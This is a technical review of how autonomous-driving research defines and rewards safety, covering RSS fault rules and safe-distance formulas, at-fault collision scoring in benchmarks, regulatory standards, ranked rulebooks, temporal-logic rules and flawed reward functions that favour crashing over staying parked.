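The larger problem is that an agent trained to lower a measure of danger may do so without becoming safer, for example by tailgating at a matched speed or by passing just outside a cyclist's predicted position. The experiments above give little direct evidence of this, but several of their scores could not have revealed it. Li and Okhrin calculated their risk figures with the same formula they used in training, and Jiang and colleagues did the same with their safety margins. Keswani and Bhattacharyya scored their agents on recorded violations and had the most mixed results. That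 may be a coincidence, since the methods and tasks also differ, but it is harder for an agent to score well on recorded violations by exploiting a flaw in a formula.

Researchers can also learn a danger measure from real crashes. Li, Zhong and colleagues trained a risk score on pairs of moments where one is clearly more dangerous than the other, such as two points in the run-up to the same crash, or a near-crash and an ordinary drive. On recordings of everyday driving, the score gave earlier and more precise warnings than representative existing measures. The method still depends on crash data, which is scarce. Even large studies of everyday driving record only hundreds of crashes over millions of miles.

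## Fault: which collisions count against the car

If a driver runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light, a plain collision count records a crash for both cars, though the waiting car did nothing wrong. nuPlan and NAVSIM avoid this by counting only at-fault collisions, meaning those that their scoring rules attribute to the ego vehicle.

Such rules need a definition of fault. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), by researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives a detailed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

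### Why no action is absolutely safe

Their argument starts from a strict definition: an action is absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. Now picture a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. Any of them could hit it, and it has nowhere to go. Whatever it does, a crash remains possible, so it has no absolutely safe action. It can't avoid getting into this position either, because any highway with more than two lanes leads to it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that forbidding the situation would amount to staying in the parking lot. (Even that would not quite do, since people hit parked cars.)

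No designer can therefore guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. The three researchers instead base their standard on the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. Drivers assume some limit to how badly others will behave, because a driver who allowed for the worst that anyone might do could not drive at all. Under the resulting standard, a car should never cause an accident and should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

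The claim that a car cannot guarantee safety is hard to dispute, but it does not clearly justify defining safety by fault. A designer could instead aim for the lowest expected harm, as Li and Okhrin do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer fault for practical reasons. Proving a very low crash rate takes an enormous amount of driving, and a crash rate does not explain why a particular car killed someone. They want a definition that matches how people interpret the law, allows driving agile enough not to block traffic, and lets engineers prove that a car complies with it. Proving compliance is the difficult part, because an innocent-looking action can lead to a crash much later.

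Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues built RSS from five common-sense rules:

1. Never run into the back of the car ahead.
2. When moving in front of another car, leave it enough room.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing a different one.

### Safe distance, danger and blame

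For one car following another, the worst case is that the front car brakes hard while the rear car, which has not yet reacted, is still accelerating. The gap is safe if the rear car can then brake to a stop without touching the front one. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

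Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The first term is the distance the rear car covers during the response time at its current speed, and the second is the extra distance it covers if it accelerates throughout. The third is its stopping distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car also moves forward while it brakes. The plus sign after the bracket turns any negative result into zero.

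The rear car has to expect the front car to brake at up to $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, and it must respond by braking at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, with a small margin added because cars always wander a little within their lanes. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, so two cars driving side by side in separate lanes are not in danger until one drifts towards the other.

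Once a following gap becomes dangerous, RSS requires a "proper response" from each car. During the response time, the rear car must not accelerate by more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. After that, it must brake by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until the gap is safe again. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. If the cars collide, the blame falls on the car or cars that failed to respond properly.

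The proper response also depends on how the danger arose. If a car swerves from the next lane into a gap that is too short, the danger arose from the change in sideways distance, so the swerving car must stop moving sideways. If it carries on, it is to blame, even though the other car hits it from behind. Similarly, if two cars are climbing a hill and the front one rolls backwards into the other, the front car is, by common sense, to blame.

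Under these definitions, cars that start at a safe distance never collide, provided that everyone responds properly and stays within the assumed limits. The proof is that a crash can only happen after the situation has become dangerous, and proper responses always end the danger before the cars touch. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the proof for cars following one another with a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step. They also generated monitors that detect when a car's behaviour departs from the model, since the proof does not cover such behaviour.

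### Is a 30-metre gap safe?

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 0.5 seconds and might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, and the front car might brake at up to 8. If the rear car is sure to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, the safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40.4 \text{ metres}$$

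This is almost exactly the two-second gap that driving instructors teach. If we assume the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead, the third term falls from 55.1 to 36.8 and the safe gap is 22.0 metres. A 30-metre gap is therefore dangerous under the first assumption but safe under the second, and it becomes safe at a braking rate of about 4.9 metres per second squared.

The other assumptions matter about as much:

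| Rear car's response time | Front car's hardest braking | Safe gap if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Safe gap if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| 1.0 s | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 36.3 m |
| 0.5 s | No limit | 65.4 m | 47.0 m |

The designer has to choose the rear car's braking figure, not just look up how well the car brakes, because the car must brake at least that hard whenever the gap becomes unsafe. Choosing 6 allows closer following but makes stops harsher. The rear car also can't know how good the front car's brakes are.

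The safest choice would be to assume the front car's braking has no limit and treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Critics of worst-case rules worry about this kind of timid driving. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at 72 km/h carries about 2,700 cars an hour at 22-metre gaps, 1,600 at 40 metres and 1,000 at 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues agree that extreme caution would stop traffic flowing normally. They also reject requiring a car to change lanes only when nobody else would have to adjust, because such a car would block traffic.

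Under the RSS proposal, regulators would set reasonable values for the model's parameters, with separate values for wet or icy roads and for robotic cars, which usually react faster than people. This is a good answer to the objection that RSS is overly cautious by design. But the disagreement then becomes one about which values to use, and RSS provides no way to choose them.

The overtaking example shows how much the definition permits. For two cars approaching each other in one lane, the safe gap is the sum of their stopping distances, including response times, and the car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and the oncoming car brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the overtaking car at 6, the safe gap is about 166 metres. The rule therefore allows a car to pull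 out with 200 metres of clear road. The situation becomes dangerous two-thirds of a second later, and both cars must be braking half a second after that. If the overtaking car carries on, it is at fault, and so is the oncoming car if it fails to brake. RSS places the mistake at the failure to abandon the overtake, slightly later than most people would, since they would blame the decision to pull out. This is reasonable only for a policy that reliably abandons the overtake when it has to.

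### Gigaflow's audit of its own collisions

Benchmark developers and users often judge fault without a formal model. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, for example, went through their self-play policy's collisions one at a time.

On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. Faulty starting positions or sensor noise caused nine. In four others, pedestrians walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action, and in the last two, other road users had run a red light. The researchers did not blame their policy for any of them.

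On Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers attributed 104 to the rule-driven cars, some of which swerved straight into the ego vehicle, and 78 to scenarios in which the ego vehicle started in contact with something. They judged the remaining five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, but found contributing factors in those too. In one, the policy was trying to escape a car approaching fast from behind.

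The raw Waymax figure is one collision per 236 scenarios, and the at-fault figure is one per 8,800. Counting only collisions judged to be the car's fault therefore improves the result by a factor of 37, which is more than most changes to a training method achieve.

The judgements about the two crashes with road users who ran a light are more debatable than some of the others, because a careful driver can sometimes see that a car is not going to stop. The paper also does not report whether its policy could have braked in time.

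The developers judged their own policy, but they released videos of every reported infraction, so readers can check the verdicts. An independent count would still be better evidence.

They also attributed most of the policy's CARLA infractions to the benchmark. Gridlock among CARLA's own cars accounted for 33%, imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights for 16%, and pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road for 20%. The last group is the hardest to excuse, since drivers are supposed to allow for people stepping off the pavement. The researchers argue that these pedestrians and cyclists don't react to a car that is trying to avoid them, and that preventing the collisions would require tuning the policy to this one type of scenario.

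### Being hit from behind in CARLA

CARLA is much stricter about rear-end collisions and counts them against the agent even when another car hits it from behind. *CaRL* lists being hit from behind as one of its agent's two main failures in CARLA, along with missing motorway exits. These collisions happen in scenarios where another car runs a red light, presumably because the agent brakes for that car and the one behind fails to stop.

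If the agent brakes and is hit from behind, the following car would normally be to blame under RSS, unless the agent had braked harder than the assumed limit. The agent still loses 41% of its score under CARLA's current coefficients, even though braking may well have been the right decision.

CARLA's rule has the advantage of requiring no judgement about blame. It also gives the agent a reason to brake early and gently, which helps prevent rear-end crashes. However, it gives the agent a reason to brake less when another driver runs a red light, and a collision with that car would probably be worse than a rear-end crash.

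### Crashes that nobody has to answer for

Fault helps engineers decide which crashes to study. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, trained a second agent to make a simulated car fail. The agent controlled a pedestrian at a crossing and the noise in the car's sensors, and its reward favoured likely ways of causing a collision. Most of the crashes it found were not the car's fault.

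The researchers then changed the reward so that a crash counted only if the car had broken the RSS distance rules beforehand. In most of the crashes found this way, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the drive. In one crash, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. Corso and colleagues warn that the choice of RSS parameters affects which failures the search finds.

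The same experiment shows that a car can follow the rules and still crash. In one example, the car braked hard but hit the pedestrian with its front corner, and RSS classified its behaviour as proper at every step. If swerving would have prevented the crash, a standard based on blame fails to count an avoidable collision against the car.

RSS addresses this in its fifth rule, which Corso and colleagues did not include in their test. If another road user fails to respond properly and the car can avoid a collision by an evasive manoeuvre, the car's proper response includes that manoeuvre, and having been in the right does not excuse it for failing to make one.

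But the rule applies only once a situation is dangerous, so it doesn't require a car to slow down early because another driver seems distracted. The evasive manoeuvre must also respect the car's duties to everyone else, so a swerve that would bring it too close to a third car may not count as an option, even if the two wouldn't touch. RSS will therefore still excuse some crashes that a good driver would have avoided. A defender could fairly reply that any rule precise enough to check will excuse some crashes of this kind.

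Excluding blameless crashes can even change which policy looks safer. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained policies by self-play while pulling them towards a small sample of recorded human driving. They tested the policies among replayed traffic and counted collisions in two ways, using NAVSIM's rule for fault:

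| Human driving used | All collisions | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% |

Training with ten minutes of human driving data made the policy worse when all collisions were counted, but better when only at-fault collisions were. This is probably because policies trained with human data tend to drive more slowly, and replayed cars can't brake in response, so more of them hit the policy's car from behind. If so, the at-fault figure is the better guide. With 30 minutes of human data, both figures improved.

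The fault rule can also count nearly unavoidable collisions against the car. On 200 especially difficult scenes, the at-fault rate of the policies trained with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that some of those collisions were physically almost impossible to avoid because a replayed car had cut in abruptly. They say that how to benchmark collisions fairly is still an open question for both industry and academia.

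Training and scoring do not have to use the same rule. *CaRL* ends a nuPlan training drive at any collision, whoever caused it. A good argument for this is that an agent penalized only for at-fault collisions has no incentive to learn to compensate for other people's mistakes.

### What regulators have adopted

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hoped that regulators would settle the parameters early. Standards bodies have instead mostly agreed on what developers must make assumptions about. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) defines a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios for safety models to consider. A later guide (IEEE, 2025) describes how to find values for those assumptions.

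The companies that must make the assumptions also helped run the group that wrote the standard. According to IEEE's June 2022 status report, the departing chair had a new position at Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. The acting chair came from Waymo and the secretary from Uber. It is hard to see who else would have had the expertise, and competitors have some incentive to check one another, but all of them benefit from flexible rules.

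Regulators have also moved towards fault, mostly in words. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, as reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, forbids systems from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It also requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, which is very close to RSS's fifth rule. In Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident, and something safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low.

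On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The draft, described in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. Neither MetaDrive's cost nor CARLA's coefficients reflect this duty.

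The draft set no numerical performance thresholds. Instead, the manufacturer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and the authorities assess it. A company whose cars keep a 30-metre gap at 72 km/h would have to justify its assumptions about braking.

The rules also compare the system with a competent and careful human driver. A guidance proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs in *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they interpret that standard, with no single approach presumed better. This leaves developers much room to judge their own cases. But the draft required independent audits, reports of safety-relevant incidents and a secure on-board data recorder, so that investigators would not have to rely on the company's account of a crash.

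The European Union has gone further and set numbers itself, at least for testing. A 2021 draft, partly reprinted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021), required a car to leave "sufficient space" to the vehicle in front and to readjust the gap after another car cuts in. The final regulation (on EUR-Lex) sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities must use. The global rules have no automatic legal force in the United States, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not copy them into its own regulations.

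## Traffic rules and when breaking one is safer

Breaking a traffic rule is sometimes safer than obeying it, and some legal actions are dangerous. A definition that counts every broken rule as an unsafe action, whether or not a crash follows, would therefore misclassify some actions. It would still be simpler than determining fault after a crash, which police and insurers often do by asking who broke a rule.

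Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist in a lane 3.5 metres wide with a solid centre line. If the cyclist takes up the metre nearest the road edge and the car is 1.8 metres wide, staying inside the line leaves a gap of 0.7 metres. Crossing the line by 80 centimetres widens the gap to 1.5 metres. If the other lane is empty, the illegal pass is safer than the legal one, although staying behind the cyclist is safer still.

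Suppose the car is driving in fog at the speed limit of 90 km/h and can see 50 metres ahead. With one second to react and braking of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 64 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry appears out of the fog, the car hits it at 54 km/h even though it never exceeded the limit.

Rule 124 of the British Highway Code sets speed limits, and Rule 125 tells drivers to adapt their speed to the conditions. Rule 125 addresses the danger much more directly but contains no number to check. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) turns parts of the Highway Code into software and distinguishes between the two rules. The researchers had to supply their own numbers for Rule 125, so their software sets separate maximum speeds for road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility,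 and applies the lowest.

There is still a good case for treating rule-breaking as a safety matter, because traffic rules let road users predict one another. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, argues that safety often means more than avoiding collisions and can require following traffic rules. In the Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, both driven by the same policy. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one case. Two copies of a policy can settle priority this way, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to have to brake.

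### Two definitions of running a red light

Whether an action counts as a violation also depends on how the rule is coded. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies in CARLA. About 84% happened as the light changed, after the car had crossed the stop line. In the Tartu training simulator, a car counts as running a light if any part of it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction when the light turns red. The researchers think this mismatch caused the violations, in which case the policy was following the rule it was trained on.

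In the other 16%, the policy pulled into the oncoming lane and drove around the stop line, which covers only the lane entering the junction. The training simulator does not penalize this, even though the car runs a red light on the wrong side of the road. The training rule therefore misses the more dangerous violations, while CARLA's score treats both kinds the same.

The researchers suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. Taken literally, this would also penalise a car that entered on green and was still crossing when the light changed, so the code would need to store the light's colour when the car enters. It is unclear why the Gigaflow policy ran very few red lights in CARLA, since its developers seem to have modelled red lights in much the same way.

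The stop-sign results have a different cause. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs, which are far more common in the city, so the researchers treated the line at every such sign as a give-way line and set no penalty for crossing it. They watched 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA. In 62%, there was nobody at the junction the car had to interact with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation, so the total number of violations is about seven times the number of dangerous ones.

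However, some of the 62% might be harmful on a real road. The policy received the exact positions of nearby vehicles, including any hidden behind a building. Road authorities often put stop signs where drivers cannot see far along the crossing road, and a car with ordinary sensors has to stop there to detect crossing traffic.

Checking in code whether a car gave way is harder than checking whether it stopped. Sisask and colleagues say they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car gave way at a stop line. In their crossing tests with a walking pedestrian, the policy stopped in 14% of cases and drove across behind the pedestrian in 71%. They count both as yielding, though a strict driving examiner might not. Dagda and colleagues instead check whether the car begins to slow down when it should give way. This is easy to compute, but a car can pass the check and still cut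 in front of someone.

### Excusing whatever the human driver did

Recorded human drives also break coded rules, which is partly why *CaRL* leaves out penalties for red lights and stop signs on nuPlan. NAVSIM v2 keeps its rules but ignores a policy's failure on a criterion if the human driver failed the same criterion in that scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026), which tests a driving model on the benchmark, gives the formula:

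$$\text{score}_m = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(\text{human}) = 0 \\ m(\text{policy}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $m$ is a single criterion, such as obeying traffic lights. According to *WA-JEPA* (2026), the excuse applies to eight of the nine criteria, including at-fault collisions and time to collision, but not to a comfort criterion that compares successive plans. It also doesn't apply in the benchmark's synthetic follow-up scenes, presumably because no human drove them.

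*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, which introduced the rule, gives the example of a driver who briefly enters the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Without the rule, a policy that did the same could score zero for the scene.

The rule assumes that when a human driver fails a criterion, either the failure is a false alarm or the driver had a good reason. But people also run red lights because they are in a hurry. If the recorded driver ran a light for that reason, the policy can run it in that scene without penalty.

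The formula also compares the policy with the human driver on each criterion without checking whether they broke the rule in the same way. If the human driver appears to clip the edge of the road because the map is off by a few centimetres, a policy that leaves the road completely in the same scene still gets full marks for staying on it. A policy that crosses the centre line to give a cyclist room is excused only if the recorded driver did the same. If that driver stayed behind the cyclist, the policy can lose points for an equally reasonable manoeuvre.

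The benchmark's developers acknowledge that human driving is not always a reliable standard and that the filter could hide important failures. I expect the filter to work best for map errors, which affect everyone who drives through the scene, and worst for deliberate violations by human drivers.

The excuse rule also makes published results harder to compare. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports two versions of the NAVSIM v2 score because the benchmark's developers corrected the code for the human filter. Papers such as *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) still use the filter.

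### Ranking rules instead of weighting them

A human driver's excuse for breaking a rule doesn't determine which of two conflicting rules an autonomous car should break. The car could choose by assigning weights to the rules and to progress, but then a large enough gain in progress could outweigh any violation. Another option is to rank the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a system that does this, which they built at the self-driving company nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*.

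In a rulebook, each rule measures how badly a drive violates it, with zero for full compliance. For example, a speeding rule can multiply the time spent over the limit by the largest excess, and a rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The car can then choose the least bad option even when every option breaks a rule.

One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. If the rules form a single list, this is a lexicographic order, like the order of words in a dictionary, so progress matters only between drives that are equal on everything ranked above it. A rulebook can also leave some rules unranked, so that a regulator fixes the important priorities and each manufacturer chooses the rest.

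If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind solid lines, a car that cannot stop in time may cross a double line to avoid an obstacle. Censi and colleagues also tested two rule orders for passing a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the line to leave more room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed more closely when the order was reversed.

Neither order of the two rules would make the car overtake a moving cyclist. Staying behind satisfies both rules and sacrifices only progress, which the researchers place near the bottom of their example hierarchy. To make the car pass, the designer would have to rank progress above the solid-line rule or write an exception for slow cyclists.

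A strict priority order can also make a crash more severe. In another test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. When avoiding at-fault collisions took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed, because no reduction in impact speed could outweigh being at fault.

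nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They argue that engineers should not be the ones to choose the priorities that concern safety and liability.

### When no two risks are equal

Take the car behind the slow lorry again, on a road with a broken centre line. Suppose the rules rank crash risk first, solid lines second and progress third, and the car makes these estimates:

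| Option | Estimated crash risk | Time lost over two kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 1 in 100,000 | 53 seconds |
| Pass with 600 metres of clear road | 2 in 100,000 | None |
| Pass with 200 metres of clear road | 1 in 20 | None |

Under a strict ranking of rules, the car waits, because waiting has the lowest crash risk. It would also wait if the lorry were moving at walking pace. Even if the first two risks were equal, a neural network would almost never give them the same estimate, so the choice between them would depend on random errors. The main objection to ranked rules in reinforcement learning is that the top rule always determines the choice and progress never counts.

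When goals are ranked by priority, the usual approach is to treat small differences as ties. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate network for each goal to predict the return from every action. At each step, the agent keeps the actions whose predicted safety is within a set tolerance of the best. It then narrows these down in the same way for each remaining goal, in order of priority.

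With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the car treats passing with 600 metres of clear road as just as safe as waiting, and rules out passing with 200 metres. Neither remaining option involves crossing a solid line, so the car chooses the one that makes more progress and passes. If the centre line were solid, it would wait.

Earlier methods used a fixed minimum instead, treating every action above it as good enough. Li and Czarnecki point out that this can produce arbitrarily bad policies and leaves little room for error. If a crash has a reward of −1, the minimum is −0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, the network's errors must stay below about 0.0005 to avoid adding bias.

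A tolerance relative to the best action avoids this problem, but small concessions can add up over a drive. If the agent gives up as much as $\tau$ at every step, the total loss can reach

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, this is 100 times the tolerance, so a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step can add up to 1 in 100. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar bound for the two highest-ranked goals. They can guarantee the exact ranking only if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which designers generally cannot know in advance.

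Thresholds answer the objection, but they bring back the trade-off that ranking was meant to avoid. Saving even one second justifies extra risk up to the tolerance, though no time saving justifies exceeding it. A designer can state a tolerance as a probability and defend it, which is harder to do with a weight. The network must also estimate risk more precisely than the tolerance, or noise in its estimates will again determine which action it chooses. This is difficult for risks as small as 1 in 10,000 because crashes are so rare in competent driving.

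### Rules written in logic

Many traffic rules concern what happens over time, such as stopping before entering a junction. Temporal logic can express them because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The 2025 survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* cites temporal logic versions of motorway and junction rules.

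*Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses temporal logic in a driving reward. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows exceptions, for example when something blocks the lane. The researchers built 1,000 such scenes in CARLA and wrote three rules: always avoid collisions, stay in lane and stay on the road. When the car approaches an obstacle, the weights on the last two rules fall from 1 to 0.1.

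This rulebook uses weights, so enough lane violations could in principle outweigh a collision, even though the researchers call it hierarchical. The best agent combined these changing weights with a method for planning whole paths. It completed most scenes, and its most common failure was returning to its lane too early. The simulator signaled to the agent when an exception applied, but a real car would have to work that out itself.

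Signal temporal logic extends the approach to measured quantities such as distance and speed. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses it in highway-env to define conditions such as "a car is in front and too close". A reward machine uses these conditions to change the reward as the drive moves from one stage to another. Krasowski goes further and uses temporal logic to guarantee that an agent follows traffic rules, but for ships at sea.

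Dagda and colleagues wrote three traffic rules, on speed, following distance and giving way, in ordinary logic without time operators. They first trained a model to copy an automated driver in CARLA, then refined it with a reward for obeying the rules. The share of checks passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. On roads labelled icy, the model passed the speed check only 43.6% of the time before refinement, because the driver it copied had often broken the rule. After refinement it always passed. But the recorded weather was only clear or rainy, so the vision model used for labelling may have labelled wet roads as icy.

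The pass rate for giving way to pedestrians changed the most, rising from zero to 100% for the best version. These figures come from about 3,600 recorded images, scored with the same checks that supplied the reward, so the model never had to complete a drive. The best version also braked more often and accelerated less than the other two refined versions. The reward has no term for reaching the destination, so only the penalty for departing from the actions of the driver it copied discourages needless braking.

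## One reward for progress and crashes

A driving agent's reward must encourage it to make progress as well as avoid crashing. The most common approach is to add up rewards for progress, subtract a penalty for a crash, and train the agent to maximise the total. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) found that most of the studies it covered simply summed their terms, and that others weighted the terms first, often with hand-tuned weights. Newer work still uses sums. *Pictura* (2026), which trains cars by self-play, has eleven terms in its reward, including one for reaching the goal, one for collisions and one for driving more than 2 metres per second over the speed limit. *CaRL* is an exception because its reward is not a sum.

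An additive reward contains no explicit figure for acceptable crash risk, but its numbers imply one. Suppose a completed overtake earns 1, staying behind the lorry earns 0 and a crash earns $-r$. If the overtake ends in a crash with probability $p$, its expected reward is $(1-p) - pr$. This is above zero, so overtaking pays, whenever

$$p < \frac{1}{1+r}$$

With a crash penalty of 10, the agent does best by overtaking whenever the risk of a crash is below 1 in 11. With a penalty of 100, the threshold is 1 in 101. To keep the agent from overtaking when the risk is above 1 in a million, the designer needs a penalty of about a million.

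Only the relative sizes of the rewards and penalties matter, because multiplying them all by ten changes no decision. Whether a penalty of 10 is large therefore depends on the reward for driving. The threshold also depends on the reward for the safe option. If waiting behind the lorry still gets the car to its destination, a little late, for a reward of 0.9, overtaking can gain only 0.1 more. The threshold for a penalty of 10 then falls from 1 in 11 to 1 in 110.

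### Parked or crashed

In the best-known check of such numbers, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find from the top robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten closely. Only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a drive, so the researchers got the rest by writing to the papers' authors.

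The simplest test by Knox and colleagues compares two drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it never leaves its parking space. Almost anyone would prefer the second, so a sensible reward function should give it the higher return. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions (in the tenth study, a crash appeared to be impossible). Seven of the nine gave the higher return to the drive that ended in a crash.

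Here are five of the nine, with returns calculated without discounting:

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, from the paper that introduced CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving from camera images (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Crowded streets (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

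The CARLA reward gave 1 point per metre of progress. It subtracted 2 points if the car ended up entirely in the wrong lane and 0.00002 points if the car was a total wreck, so the penalty for the wreck itself cancelled out a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. In the 2018 city-driving study, the penalty for hitting a vehicle was 100 points, but the agent received points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second, so at 60 km/h it made up the penalty in 0.2 seconds.

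The roundabout reward also subtracts 0.1 at every step to encourage speed. This adds up to 50 points over the 50-second time limit, while a crash subtracts only about 11, so a car stuck behind an obstacle would lose less by driving into it than by waiting until time runs out. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same failure as a general risk of rewards that penalise lost time.

All nine of these reward functions score a completed drive far above a crash, mostly because a crash ends the drive and forfeits the rest of the reward. They therefore favour completing the drive safely when the agent can do so. The test matters when the agent can't complete the drive safely. On an icy road where every trip would end in a crash, seven of the nine would still favour setting out.

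### Rewarding behaviour instead of results

Thirteen of the 19 publications also used reward shaping, extra reward for behaviour the designer thinks will help rather than for outcomes. Two more were borderline. For example, designers rewarded overtaking or keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised changing lanes or straying from the lane centre.

Shaping can speed up learning by rewarding an agent during a long drive instead of only at the end, but it can also reward the wrong action. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give a wobbling cyclist more room. In one of the ten studies, the agent gained 0.5 for overtaking, lost 0.25 for changing lanes and lost 10 for crashing. With one lane change per overtake, forty overtakes offset the penalty for a crash, even without the reward for speed. Knox and colleagues quote a milder example from a racing-game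 study, in which the designers acknowledged that their cars took poor lines through corners because the reward favoured the middle of the track.

There is a safe way to shape a reward, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$ and pays the agent for changes in the score:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over a drive add up to the final score minus the starting score, whatever happens in between. If the score is highest at the lane centre, a car that moves aside for a cyclist loses some reward and gets it back when it returns to the centre. Shaping gives the agent earlier feedback without changing which policy is best, as long as all drives end with the same score.

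Eight of the ten closely studied papers used shaping, and none of those eight separated it from the true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind. Only the other two had reward functions that passed the parked-versus-crash test. I doubt this is a coincidence, though the cause may be more general than shaping. Most of the failing functions rewarded the agent at every step for driving, and hundreds of small rewards add up to more than a crash penalty of 10 or 100.

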